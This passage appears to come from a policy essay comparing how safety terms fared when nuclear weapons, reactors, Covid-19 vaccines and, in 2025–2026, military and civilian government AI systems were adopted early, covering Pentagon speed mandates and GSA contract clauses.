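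The end of the Cold War did more for safety than the retrofit campaign had. The Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the weapons laboratories, judged in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995) that retiring weapons had helped to resolve most of the panel's concerns. In 1998, however, Plummer and Greenwood reported that the oldest remaining weapons still had no strong links with coded signals, and that their firing systems had no space for such links. These weapons had been designed before the links were invented, and the lack of space made retrofitting much harder.

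### Missiles with several warheads

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, lets one missile deliver warheads to several different targets. This gives an advantage to whoever attacks first. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead on each missile, the attacker would need 200 missiles to attack every silo, but it has only 100. With three on each missile, it would need 67 and have 33 left over.

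American officials still wanted MIRVs because the Soviet Union was building more missiles and working on missile defences, and extra warheads were a cheap way to get through those defences. The United States began flight tests in 1968 and deployed its first MIRVs in 1970, while it was negotiating with the Soviet Union in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union soon deployed its own MIRVs on larger missiles that could carry more warheads.

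Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like. His regret does not show that the Soviet Union would have agreed to a ban, though critics of the decision often cite it as evidence that the United States missed a chance to ban MIRVs.

The best argument that a MIRV ban was possible is that each side could watch the other's flight tests from a distance, and neither would have relied on a MIRV it had never flown. A ban on flight tests would therefore have been fairly easy to check, and the best time to agree on one was before the Americans first tested their system in 1968. After that, a ban would have left the United States with the only proven MIRV, so the Soviet Union had good reason to refuse.

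Sceptics reply that neither side made an offer the other could accept. In 1970 the United States proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but with inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow had always rejected. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let it catch up. Without inspections, the Americans could not have counted the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. On this view, Soviet leaders wanted MIRVs for their large missiles and would not have given them up whatever the Americans did.

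The sceptics have the better case against the claim that a ban was easily achievable, but American testing probably made the most easily verified kind of ban harder to negotiate. After deployment, a ban would also have required both sides to dismantle weapons. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, a treaty that would have removed MIRVs from all land-based missiles. It never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002 in response to the United States leaving the treaty that limited missile defences.

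### Missile defence by 2004

In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the armed forces to begin operating a defence against long-range missiles in 2004. Its interceptors, based in Alaska and California, are meant to destroy a warhead in space by colliding with it. An American weapon normally has to pass operational tests, realistic trials with its intended users, before full production. The Pentagon installed the first interceptors before finishing these tests and planned to improve them as it learned more.

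Supporters of the order argued that North Korea might soon be able to reach American cities and that a limited defence was better than none. They also expected to learn from running a real system. Their argument is stronger for an interceptor than it would be for a new bomb, because an interceptor that misses leaves the country about as safe as it would have been without one, unless its leaders take greater risks because they trust the system.

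The interceptors later hit their targets in only a little over half of their tests, even though the crews usually knew roughly when to expect the target. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, blamed test failures, delays and rising costs on the decision to develop, test and build the system at the same time. By the time a test revealed a fault in a newer version of the interceptor, the Pentagon had already accepted some that would need repair.

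The order postponed a safety term, testing before use, but the harm was mostly lower reliability and higher cost. The Pentagon's testers and the auditors could still criticise the system, and often did, but they could not keep it out of service because the president had already set the deployment date.

### What the cases share, and what they leave out

In most of these disputes, the people who wanted a safer weapon had no way to withhold it. The exceptions were Kennedy, who could withhold weapons from the allies, and Walske, who could hold up Safeguard, and both got much of what they asked for. Peurifoy and Fowler had evidence that was at least as good, but the bombs were already on the aircraft, so they could only try to persuade. This fits the bargaining models, which predict that power goes to whoever loses less by holding out.

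The retrofits also competed with new weapons for money, engineers and factories. An official could sincerely support a retrofit and still put it off every year, because only the new weapons had delivery dates. The same obstacle probably exists for software, although a program is easier to alter than a bomb with no room inside.

These cases cannot show how often early deployment weakens safety terms, because people tend to study the weapons that caused trouble. If a weapon went into service early and its makers added the missing safeguards on time, Congress and historians had little reason to examine it. A fair test would list every weapon that entered service in the same years, including those that waited for their safety work, and compare how long each went without the safeguards its engineers had asked for.

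Even within the nuclear stockpile, different cases support different conclusions. In 1988 officials discovered a serious fault in a nuclear artillery shell already in service. They had dealt with it by 1990, quickly enough that Drell's panel called their response exemplary.

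## Reactors and vaccines, two civilian races with different safety outcomes

Most of the engineers who wanted safer nuclear weapons had no power to keep a dangerous one out of service, but civilian regulators can often block a technology they consider unsafe. An American electricity company cannot run a reactor without a licence, and a drug company cannot distribute a new vaccine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows it.

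Regulators of both reactors and vaccines have faced pressure to move quickly. In the 1960s the reactor regulator let orders get years ahead of safety research, and it spent the next two decades catching up. In 2020 American and European regulators kept their main testing requirements for Covid-19 vaccines, although governments took over much of the manufacturers' liability.

### Who would pay for a reactor accident

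In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both promote and regulate the industry. The AEC gave a company a construction permit if it offered "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant safely, and required answers to the remaining questions before granting an operating licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor safety in 1975, writes in its official history that AEC officials knew this two-step process was debatable but saw no other way to develop nuclear power quickly. The process postponed safety terms until the company had spent most of its money, when refusing a licence would do the most damage.

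In 1956, a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to be confident that the reactor would not endanger the public. The commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit anyway, but labelled it "conditional". Harold Vance, one of the three, admitted that they would not ordinarily grant a permit without assurance of safety, but said that waiting for that assurance might delay a very important programme. Ten years later, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the reactor's fuel melted, though little radioactivity escaped.

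The companies also had safety worries, mainly about who would pay for an accident. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get but too little for a disaster. Consolidated Edison said it would build its Indian Point plant near New York but not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois without government indemnity.

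Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that August. The act added $500 million of government cover to the insurers' $60 million and limited the industry's total liability for one accident to $560 million. Nobody had a reliable estimate of what an accident might cost. According to the NRC's history, Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million rather arbitrarily because he did not want the government's commitment to be unlimited.

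Nobody knows whether General Electric would have carried out its threat, since Congress gave way without testing it. The company had already started building at Dresden and would have lost money by stopping. But Congress and the AEC badly wanted private reactors, and General Electric had a strong outside option because it could stay out of the business.

The industry's need for the act also helped people who wanted stricter licensing. Anderson, angry about the Lake Erie permit, attached three reforms to the indemnity bill. They gave the advisory committee legal status, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every application. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them to avoid endangering the indemnity. Safety bargaining in 1957 therefore protected the companies from unlimited liability, but it also gave Anderson procedures that the AEC would not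 have adopted on its own.

### Reactors sold at a loss

Utilities still hesitated, because coal was cheap and familiar. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the whole of the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. The industry called this a "turnkey" contract, since the buyer would only have to turn a key to start the plant. As Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, recounts, General Electric expected to lose money on the deal but hoped to start a market. (Walker was the NRC's historian, and says that the agency gave him full access to its records and no instructions.)

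Westinghouse matched the offer, and the two companies sold twelve more turnkey plants over the next three years. They lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped in 1966. By then utilities were ordering reactors without a fixed price. Walker gives these figures for American orders:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 17% |
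| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

Buyers had some good reasons to order nuclear plants. Coal plants faced growing complaints about air pollution, and utilities that shared power with their neighbours could use a larger plant. But the prices they relied on were a poor guide to costs. Philip Sporn, a former head of a large power company, warned Congress that General Electric, under unusually fierce competition, had based its Oyster Creek bid on extrapolation instead of experience. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), which counts 14 turnkey plants where Walker counts 13, finds that utilities ordered most of the plants before real construction and operating costs were available.

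A cheap first contract worked for reactors much as one-dollar subscriptions may work for AI, except that an agency can cancel a subscription after a year. A utility could cancel a reactor order, usually at a loss, but once it finished the plant it was committed for decades.

Nearly all of these orders were for light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. Westinghouse had developed its version for the Navy's submarines. The economist Robin Cowan argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that this early adoption and the heavy development that accompanied it gave light water a lead that other designs never made up, although many experts considered it inferior. Bupp and Derian, two historians of the industry quoted in *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, say that light water's only remaining competitor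 by the end of 1975 was Canada's heavy-water design. Britain and France had spent 15 years on a gas-cooled alternative and sold the last of these reactors in 1967.

This is the kind of lock-in that Arthur's model predicts, and it narrowed the regulator's choices. An official who came to doubt light-water reactors in 1970 could ask for changes to them, but could not easily move utilities to a different design. Another design would not necessarily have been safer. A core with a lot of graphite heats up slowly when it loses its coolant, but graphite can also burn, as it did in a British reactor at Windscale in 1957. Cowan's argument that light water was inferior also has to rely on comparisons with designs that never had the same chance to improve.

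### Orders ahead of the safety research

When the rush began, nobody had run a commercial reactor much larger than 200 megawatts. Between the Oyster Creek order and the plant's opening in 1969, the AEC issued permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. From 1965 to 1970, its regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%. The time needed to get a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months over the same period, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

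Larger reactors created a new danger. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it can melt if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. In small plants, experts trusted the containment building to hold the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. But manufacturers had enlarged their reactors without enlarging the containment buildings in proportion, and in October 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melting core might break through. From then on, public safety depended heavily on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the fuel with water after a leak.

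The AEC had little evidence that this system would work. It had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but poor management, design changes and lack of money kept delaying it. The regulatory staff complained, without success, when the AEC moved safety research money to its favoured project, the fast breeder reactor.

Late in 1970, engineers at the Idaho site ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. They let the water escape and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The result meant that the methods engineers used to predict such an accident had missed something important. It did not prove that the real systems would fail, because the model was a poor copy of a power reactor, whose core was 144 inches long.

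The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and withheld information about them even from the congressional committee that supervised it. In June 1971 it published interim rules that limited how much heat a reactor could generate, without waiting for its own task force to finish studying the problem. According to the NRC's history, the AEC wanted to settle the matter before a public argument could slow licensing.

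The haste had the opposite effect. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, called the interim rules vague and meaningless, and some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts. The AEC then held public hearings from January 1972 to July 1973. Under questioning, laboratory engineers testified that they did not trust the computer programs that manufacturers used to show their cooling systems were adequate. The testimony showed that the AEC had been licensing large reactors with more confidence than its own specialists had, although the hearings uncovered no proven defect.

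The final rule of December 1973 lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel in a loss-of-coolant accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F, and limited how manufacturers could calculate that temperature. When the Idaho test reactor finally ran a full loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted.

The AEC's defenders can fairly say that its engineers were right to expect the systems to work, and that waiting for proof would have stopped the industry for 15 years. But the AEC did not know that they would work when it issued the permits, and it could not have learned this from a good operating record, because only 11 plants were running in the middle of 1971. If each had carried a 1% chance of a meltdown every year, which is far too high, the chance of seeing none in five years would still have been about 58%.

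### How the regulator regained power

The terms did become stricter after the orders, often because critics had found a way to cause delay. Utilities at first refused to build cooling towers for the warm water their plants discharged into rivers. They changed their minds when lawsuits and postponements began to cost more than the towers, and by 1971 most plants planned for inland waters had some form of cooling. That July, a federal court ruled that the AEC had failed to properly assess the environmental effects of new plants. The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, accepted the ruling and told the industry not to expect the agency to fight its political battles.

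Some safety concessions required little change. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission proposed cutting the limits on radioactive emissions from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100, but most plants were already releasing less than 3% of what the old limits allowed.

Congress then split the AEC, and from 1975 the NRC had safety as its main job. In March 1979 it ordered five plants to close because of a mistake in their earthquake calculations. Two weeks later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It required plants to retrofit their control rooms and instruments and to adopt new training and emergency plans. It also imposed fire-protection rules on plants already running, because a 1975 fire had burned through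 control cables at Browns Ferry in Alabama, a plant whose order had helped set off the rush.

This is good evidence that early adoption does not always leave a regulator powerless. An agency that can close a plant keeps a great deal of bargaining power, even when the plant is expensive. But using that power late was costly, because owners had to rebuild parts of finished plants, and engineers often had to analyse each plant separately because the plants differed so much. In the 1980s the NRC also limited its own power to require retrofits. Unless a retrofit is needed for adequate protection of the public, it must improve safety substantially and by enough to justify its cost. Safety requirements that the AEC could have written into a permit now have to pass that test.

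Not every retrofit was made, either. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, claimed that 76 high-priority safety improvements were still missing from at least 62 plants, and that the NRC had declared some of these problems "resolved" as early as 1978. The group was campaigning for tougher regulation, and a missing improvement does not show how dangerous a plant was. But its complaint describes a familiar way for a postponed safety term to fail, in which the regulator marks a problem resolved and nobody checks the equipment.

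The timing only partly supports the common view that retrofits caused the collapse of the American market for new reactors. Atomic Insights notes that orders dried up about five years before Three Mile Island. Earlier safety rules may have contributed, but electricity demand was also growing more slowly after 1973, and buyers had learned what reactors really cost. By 1984, *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, was advising suppliers to prepare for three to five more years without an order.

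### The FDA's terms for a vaccine

Covid-19 was killing hundreds of Americans a day in the summer of 2020, and several companies were racing to produce a vaccine. President Donald Trump, who faced an election on 3 November, said approval could come as early as October, as CenterWatch reported in *Drugmakers Pledge Science over Speed in Vaccine Trials*.

In an emergency, the FDA can authorise a medical product before full approval. The legal standard is low, since the FDA needs only to find it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. In March 2020 it allowed hospitals to treat Covid-19 patients with the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, despite little evidence, and withdrew the permission in June. The FDA asked for much stronger evidence for vaccines, which are given to healthy people and cannot be removed afterwards. At the end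 of June it said that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective.

On 8 September the heads of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, published a joint promise to apply for authorisation only after a large final-stage (Phase 3) trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective (Pfizer, *COVID-19 Vaccine Maker Pledge*). The trial had to meet the requirements of regulators such as the FDA. According to Michigan Public (2020), the companies wanted to raise public confidence and counter fears of political pressure.

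The pledge carried no penalty, so it was not a safety term. It also added little to what the FDA already expected of the companies. Its main value was probably that it reassured each company about the others. A company that feared a rival might apply in October with incomplete data now had some reason to think the rival would wait, and any company that broke the pledge would have had to do so publicly.

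The FDA wrote its more detailed terms in September, but they were not published for several weeks. BioCentury's *Bourla, FDA leaders say two-month follow-up key to timing for COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) attributes the delay to a hold by the Trump administration. Two unnamed officials denied that anyone had blocked the document and said it had been under review, according to GBH's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). On 6 October the FDA disclosed some of its advice to vaccine makers in briefing papers for a meeting of its outside advisers. It released the full guidance hours later, according to *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists.

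In its guidance, the FDA asked for a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, so half the participants had to have been followed for at least that long. Side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks, so two months would catch most of them. The FDA also wanted safety data on more than 3,000 vaccinated people and at least five severe Covid-19 cases in the placebo group. Without severe cases to compare, nobody could tell whether the vaccine prevented serious illness or made it worse.

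These terms made authorisation before the election very unlikely. Trump complained on Twitter that they would make it harder to speed up vaccines. But the companies did not ask for weaker terms, and Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry Backs Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization* (2020) describes the industry as supporting them. Pfizer's chief executive published a letter ten days later explaining how the two-month requirement would affect his company's timetable.

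Some people thought the standard was too weak. At the advisers' meeting on 22 October, the consumer representative, Sheldon Toubman, asked whether two months was "a little short" and noted that the World Health Organization recommended three, as RAPS reported in *FDA's COVID-19 vaccine adcomm raises questions*. The advisers broadly agreed that the agency should not accept less than its October terms, according to a later FDA summary.

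The wait for follow-up data on the first vaccine was short. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine appeared to be more than 90% effective, and it applied to the FDA on 20 November, once it had the two months of safety data. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, so its review took longer than the wait. European regulators also required results from the large trial. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December and the European Union on 21 December.

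More than a thousand Americans a day were dying by then, so even an eleven-day delay was serious, and those who wanted to move faster had a real argument. The government had already reduced the harm from such delays by paying several companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked, so that production did not have to wait for approval. It ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, payable only if the FDA authorised the vaccine, so the company could gain nothing by delivering early without the regulator's consent.

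### Liability gave way

The manufacturers got much more of what they wanted on liability. In the United States, the 2005 Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act lets the health secretary protect the makers of emergency medical products from lawsuits. The secretary used it for Covid-19 products in March 2020, months before any vaccine had finished its trials. An injured person could sue a manufacturer only for wilful misconduct and otherwise had to apply to a federal compensation fund.

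The European Union kept its ordinary product liability law, so patients could still sue manufacturers. But the contracts that the European Commission negotiated required member states to indemnify manufacturers for certain claims.

The vaccine companies' case for protection from lawsuits resembled the reactor industry's in 1957. They would be quickly supplying hundreds of millions of healthy people, and even a very rare side effect, or a false claim of one, could lead to enormous lawsuits. Governments wanted doses urgently and had few suppliers to choose from, so a company that refused to sell without protection was in a strong position. It is also reasonable to argue that a state that wants everyone to take a vaccine quickly should pay for the harm. But once lawsuits no longer threatened the manufacturers much, keeping them careful depended more on the FDA's testing terms.

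Even a trial with 20,000 vaccinated people will probably miss a side effect that occurs in one person in 100,000. In April 2021 American officials recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after finding six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses. The pause lasted ten days and was easy to order because the country had two other vaccines in good supply. In 1971, by contrast, closing the 11 reactors, as some critics demanded, would have taken power from utilities that were already short of it.

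### Russia approves first

Russia's health ministry registered Sputnik V on 11 August 2020, before its Phase 3 trial had begun. The two early trials had 76 participants in total, enough to look for common side effects and an immune response but too few to measure protection. The Gamaleya institute, which developed the vaccine, belonged to the same ministry. The vaccine was named after the first satellite, and President Vladimir Putin announced it as the first registered Covid-19 vaccine in the world.

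Russia's gamble on approving Sputnik V early seems to have succeeded medically. Interim results in *The Lancet* in February 2021 put the vaccine's effectiveness at 91.6%, although some outside scientists questioned the data. However, most Russians polled by the Levada Center in early 2021 did not want the vaccine. Distrust of vaccines in Russia predated Sputnik V, so early approval cannot fully explain the low demand. The European Medicines Agency began reviewing the vaccine in March 2021 but did not approve it during the pandemic.

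### Which explanations the cases can separate

Four conditions could explain why testing terms held for American vaccines and slipped for reactors.

| Condition | US reactors, 1963–71 | US vaccines, 2020 | Sputnik V, August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority that could block use | The AEC, which also promoted reactors | The FDA, which did not develop vaccines for sale | The ministry that owned the developer |
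| Agreement among rivals | None, and a price war | Joint pledge by nine companies | Developer did not sign the pledge |
| Measurable standard | None for emergency cooling until 1971 | 50% effectiveness and two months' follow-up | No large trial required before registration |
| Need for public trust | Weak, since customers could not refuse a reactor's electricity | Strong, since people could refuse the vaccine | Strong, for the same reason |

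The legal power to block a product was not enough by itself. The AEC had that power over every reactor, and Russia's health ministry had it over Sputnik V, but both also wanted the product to succeed. A commercial need for trust was not enough either, because Sputnik V needed willing patients as much as Pfizer's vaccine did. A published standard also seems to matter. In the same year and under the same president, the FDA was much easier to hurry over hydroxychloroquine, for which it had set no numerical standard, than over vaccines. The comparison is imperfect, since doctors gave the drug to patients who were already ill.

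Weak liability cannot explain why reactors and American vaccines had different safety outcomes, because companies obtained liability protection in both cases. The comparison also shows that a government can concede one safety term and keep another. A government desperate for a product may compromise on who pays for harm and still insist on testing.

The effect of the companies' pledge is much harder to isolate. It relied on the FDA's requirements, and no signatory tested it by applying early. If the FDA had dropped its terms in October, the pledge might have held the companies back, or one of them might have decided that a weaker trial now met the regulator's requirements. The FDA's independence is also hard to separate from the pledge. The law lets the health secretary, a political appointee, authorise products in an emergency, and he delegates that power to the agency. He could have overruled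 its scientists, but after September he would have done so on behalf of an industry that had publicly asked him not to.

Vaccines were also easier to test than reactors. A trial with tens of thousands of volunteers can measure a vaccine's main effects within months, but no such trial exists for a reactor meltdown. The AEC might have done badly even with the FDA's independence, because it had no two-month test to require. Sputnik V comes closest to separating the effect of independence from that of testability, since the vaccine was easy to test but its regulator had a stake in its success. Russia relaxed the testing requirement, which favours independence as an explanation, but its government differed from the American one in too many other respects for one vaccine to settle the question.

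## Government procurement rules that reward early adoption

The FDA could hold vaccine makers to its terms partly because it had no vaccine of its own to sell. The US Defense Department lacks that independence with military AI because it buys the systems, uses them and writes many of the rules for testing them. Its instructions to its own staff therefore largely determine who can wait without being put at a disadvantage.

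On 9 January 2026 the Department of War issued three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) examines their practical effects on contractors. The AI strategy, which department head Pete Hegseth signed, is the most relevant to safety bargaining because it changes what officials and suppliers lose by waiting.

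### What waiting costs under the January memorandum

In the Department of War's memorandum, Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins", and tells officials to accept that slowness is more dangerous than imperfect alignment. He estimates neither danger, and which is greater must depend on how the AI is used. An agent that recommends targets badly can kill people, while a chatbot that summarises travel rules badly wastes time. In the unclassified text, he applies the same principle to both.

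The department's Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how quickly the leading AI projects deploy and send the figures to the deputy secretary every month. It must also measure how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help their missions. The department will rely mainly on these last two measures to decide which efforts to fund and which to drop.

Suppose two offices receive the same planning tool in January. The first starts using it at once, and the second spends three months negotiating access to the supplier's logs. At the end of the year, the first office can report twelve months of use and the second only nine. The usage figures will not show whether access to the logs prevented an accident. A good measure of mission impact would partly correct this, because a tool that produces bad plans should score badly. But an office can count log-ins within a week, while the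 damage from a rare fault may take years to appear.

Commanders face similar pressure. Exercises and experiments that make no meaningful use of AI go to the department's cost office for a possible change in funding. A commander who leaves a system out because it seems unready may therefore have to defend the exercise's budget.

Hegseth also wants suppliers to deliver models quickly enough for the department to deploy them within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a "primary procurement criterion". A supplier that holds a model back for further evaluation now risks losing the sale to one that does not. To meet the deadline, officials planning a 45-day test would have to shorten it, start it before the model's release or finish it with the model already in use.

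The department can reasonably defend the deadline on the grounds that newer models are often more robust. If a developer replaces its best model every 60 days, a 45-day test leaves only 15 days in which the tested model is still the latest. An extensively tested old model may also be worse than a lightly tested new one. This supports faster tests, and perhaps tests that cover only what has changed, but it gives less support to a fixed 30-day deadline for every use, since a targeting tool needs more checking than a drafting tool.

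A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes contracting, security authorisations, and test and evaluation. An official who finds a test inconvenient can now ask the board to waive it, and the office that wrote the requirement has to defend it again.

The board cannot waive an act of Congress, such as the law that requires operational tests of major weapons. However, the department itself sets much of the policy on military AI. Directive 3000.09, for example, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The board's power to waive non-statutory requirements could extend to such rules, though the board might not use it that way.

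The memorandum also requires an office that refuses the AI office's request for data to justify the refusal to an under secretary within seven days. It requires no explanation for agreeing, so a busy official has a reason to agree.

The "any lawful use" clause mainly affects the position of suppliers. Hegseth gave the department 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to add the clause to every contract for AI services. Before that, a contracting officer could accept a usage restriction in return for a lower price or earlier delivery. An officer who has no authority to waive the clause cannot make that trade, which strengthens the department's bargaining position. A supplier that refuses the clause, as Anthropic did, also risks losing all its AI business with the department, not just one contract.

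Under the clause, the department can still test a model for a year, require a human to approve every strike, or ban certain uses, but the officials who set these limits can usually lift them.

### A rule that makes suppliers easier to replace

One part of the memorandum reduces dependence on suppliers by requiring managers who buy AI to insist on modular designs. The interfaces and documentation must be good enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help. This lowers switching costs and, as in the hospital example, makes a buyer's threat to leave over a safety term more credible.

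GenAI.mil works in a similar direction. It opened with Google's Gemini, and the department later added Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and ChatGPT.

The department can use this bargaining power to demand fuller logs from a supplier, or to reject the supplier's ban on a particular use.

Even with a common interface, engineers who replace a model have to retest whatever they built on the old one, because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) cite reports that the armed forces were struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, and they wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. The Government Accountability Office reported in January 2025 that 14 of the 20 weapon programmes it examined used modular designs at least to some extent,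 but that the department needed better planning to get the benefits.

### The department's case for speed

The department's first reason for haste is that adversaries will not wait. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the effort, as saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era". If an enemy changes its drones every few weeks, a countermeasure that takes a year to approve may arrive after the threat has changed. This argument is strong for battlefield software but much weaker for the office work that many people do on GenAI.mil, where a month's delay in adopting a chatbot would give an enemy little advantage.

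Michael also objects to companies setting limits on lawful military uses of AI. Toh and Mullins quote him as saying that the rules of the US military cannot be in the hands of a single company. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but they have no say over who runs an AI developer. This is a good reason for public authorities to decide, but it does not settle which one. It would equally support a law from Congress limiting what the department may do with AI.

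The Department of War's memorandum on defences against drones illustrates its complaint about old approval processes. The memorandum, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, forbids the services to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The department aims to cut some approvals from months to days or weeks. Ending a duplicate review saves time with little loss of safety.

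That memorandum also tells approvers to treat delay as an operational risk and to document every refusal, but it keeps the first safety review and specifies which repeat reviews to drop. The January AI strategy is less carefully written, because it lists testing among the possible blockers without distinguishing needless repeat tests from first tests. An official who is judged on speed benefits from removing either kind.

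### Nearly free products

Outside the armed forces, low prices create some of the same pressure to adopt AI early as Hegseth's deadlines. Besides the agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at a dollar or less, GSA announced in September 2025 that agencies could have Grok for 42 cents for 18 months. It also arranged for agencies with Microsoft's most expensive government licence, G5, to get Copilot free for up to a year.

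An offer that expires discourages delay, because an agency that spends six months of a one-year offer negotiating over audits gets only six months of nearly free use. The low price also takes away a bargaining tool, since a supplier is unlikely to change its terms to save a one-dollar sale. But the supplier may still want the agency as a paying customer later, and the agency can use that interest by stating early which terms a full-price contract must contain.

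Microsoft had already used free products to win government business. President Joe Biden asked technology companies for help in 2021 after serious cyberattacks on federal agencies. Microsoft promised $150 million in technical services and offered agencies its more advanced security products free for a limited time, with consultants to install them.

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in November 2024 that former Microsoft employees saw the company's offer of free products as a way to lock government agencies in. They said that replacing the products after the free period would be costly and cumbersome, so agencies would have little choice but to pay for the more expensive licence. They also said the plan worked and competitors lost business. Microsoft replied that its only aim was to meet an urgent government request to improve security, and that agencies were free to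 use other suppliers afterwards.

The former employees' accounts are good evidence of what the sellers expected, but weaker evidence that the agencies made a bad choice, because the agencies needed better security quickly and got it. ProPublica's findings concern money and competition, and do not show that any agency gave up a safety term. Security software is also harder to remove than a chatbot because it runs throughout an agency's systems. An AI agent with access to the same systems would be more comparable to Microsoft's case.

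### GSA writes its terms down

While GSA was arranging cheap access, it was finishing its standard contract clause for large language models. It issued the final version on 28 September 2026, and the clause took effect on 19 October. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause is for now a "class deviation", a change GSA makes to its own purchasing rules, and formal rulemaking with public comment will follow. The clause applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

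| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any contract for "AI capabilities" | Those in which a language model processes government data | Those in which the model is a material feature and directly receives or produces government data |
| Government's licence | Irrevocable, for any lawful government purpose | Narrower | A licence to use the model |
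| Foreign AI components | Banned | American systems preferred | American systems preferred |

The March draft also barred AI systems from refusing tasks because of their suppliers' own policies. Law firms disagreed about whether GSA kept this rule in June. Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA removed it, while Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) lists a "no refusals" requirement among the obligations that remained. The first account is more convincing because it identifies the provision that GSA deleted.

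The final clause contains several real safety terms. Suppliers must give the government "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight and intervention, and a record that summarises the steps an AI agent takes. They must report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) adds that suppliers must give 30 days' written notice before material changes such as replacing the model, and must let the government export its data in open or standard formats. An agency therefore has a month to examine a replacement model before it arrives, and can switch suppliers more easily if it objects to the change.

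Suppliers won concessions as well. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the final definition of the government's data leaves out metadata and logs, which auditors often want. GSA also replaced a detailed duty of political neutrality with "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The clause still overrides a supplier's commercial terms, including any usage restriction that conflicts with it. Such conflicts may be uncommon because most of the clause concerns data.

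GSA's terms are evidence that a government can adopt AI quickly and still add monitoring and exit rights. They came after months of industry objections, and each side got some protection. The negotiation worked partly because GSA was setting terms for future purchases and did not have to withdraw a product an agency already relied on.

### The June order and memorandum

President Trump signed two documents with competing aims in June 2026. One, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. Participating developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and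 other advanced cyber tasks.

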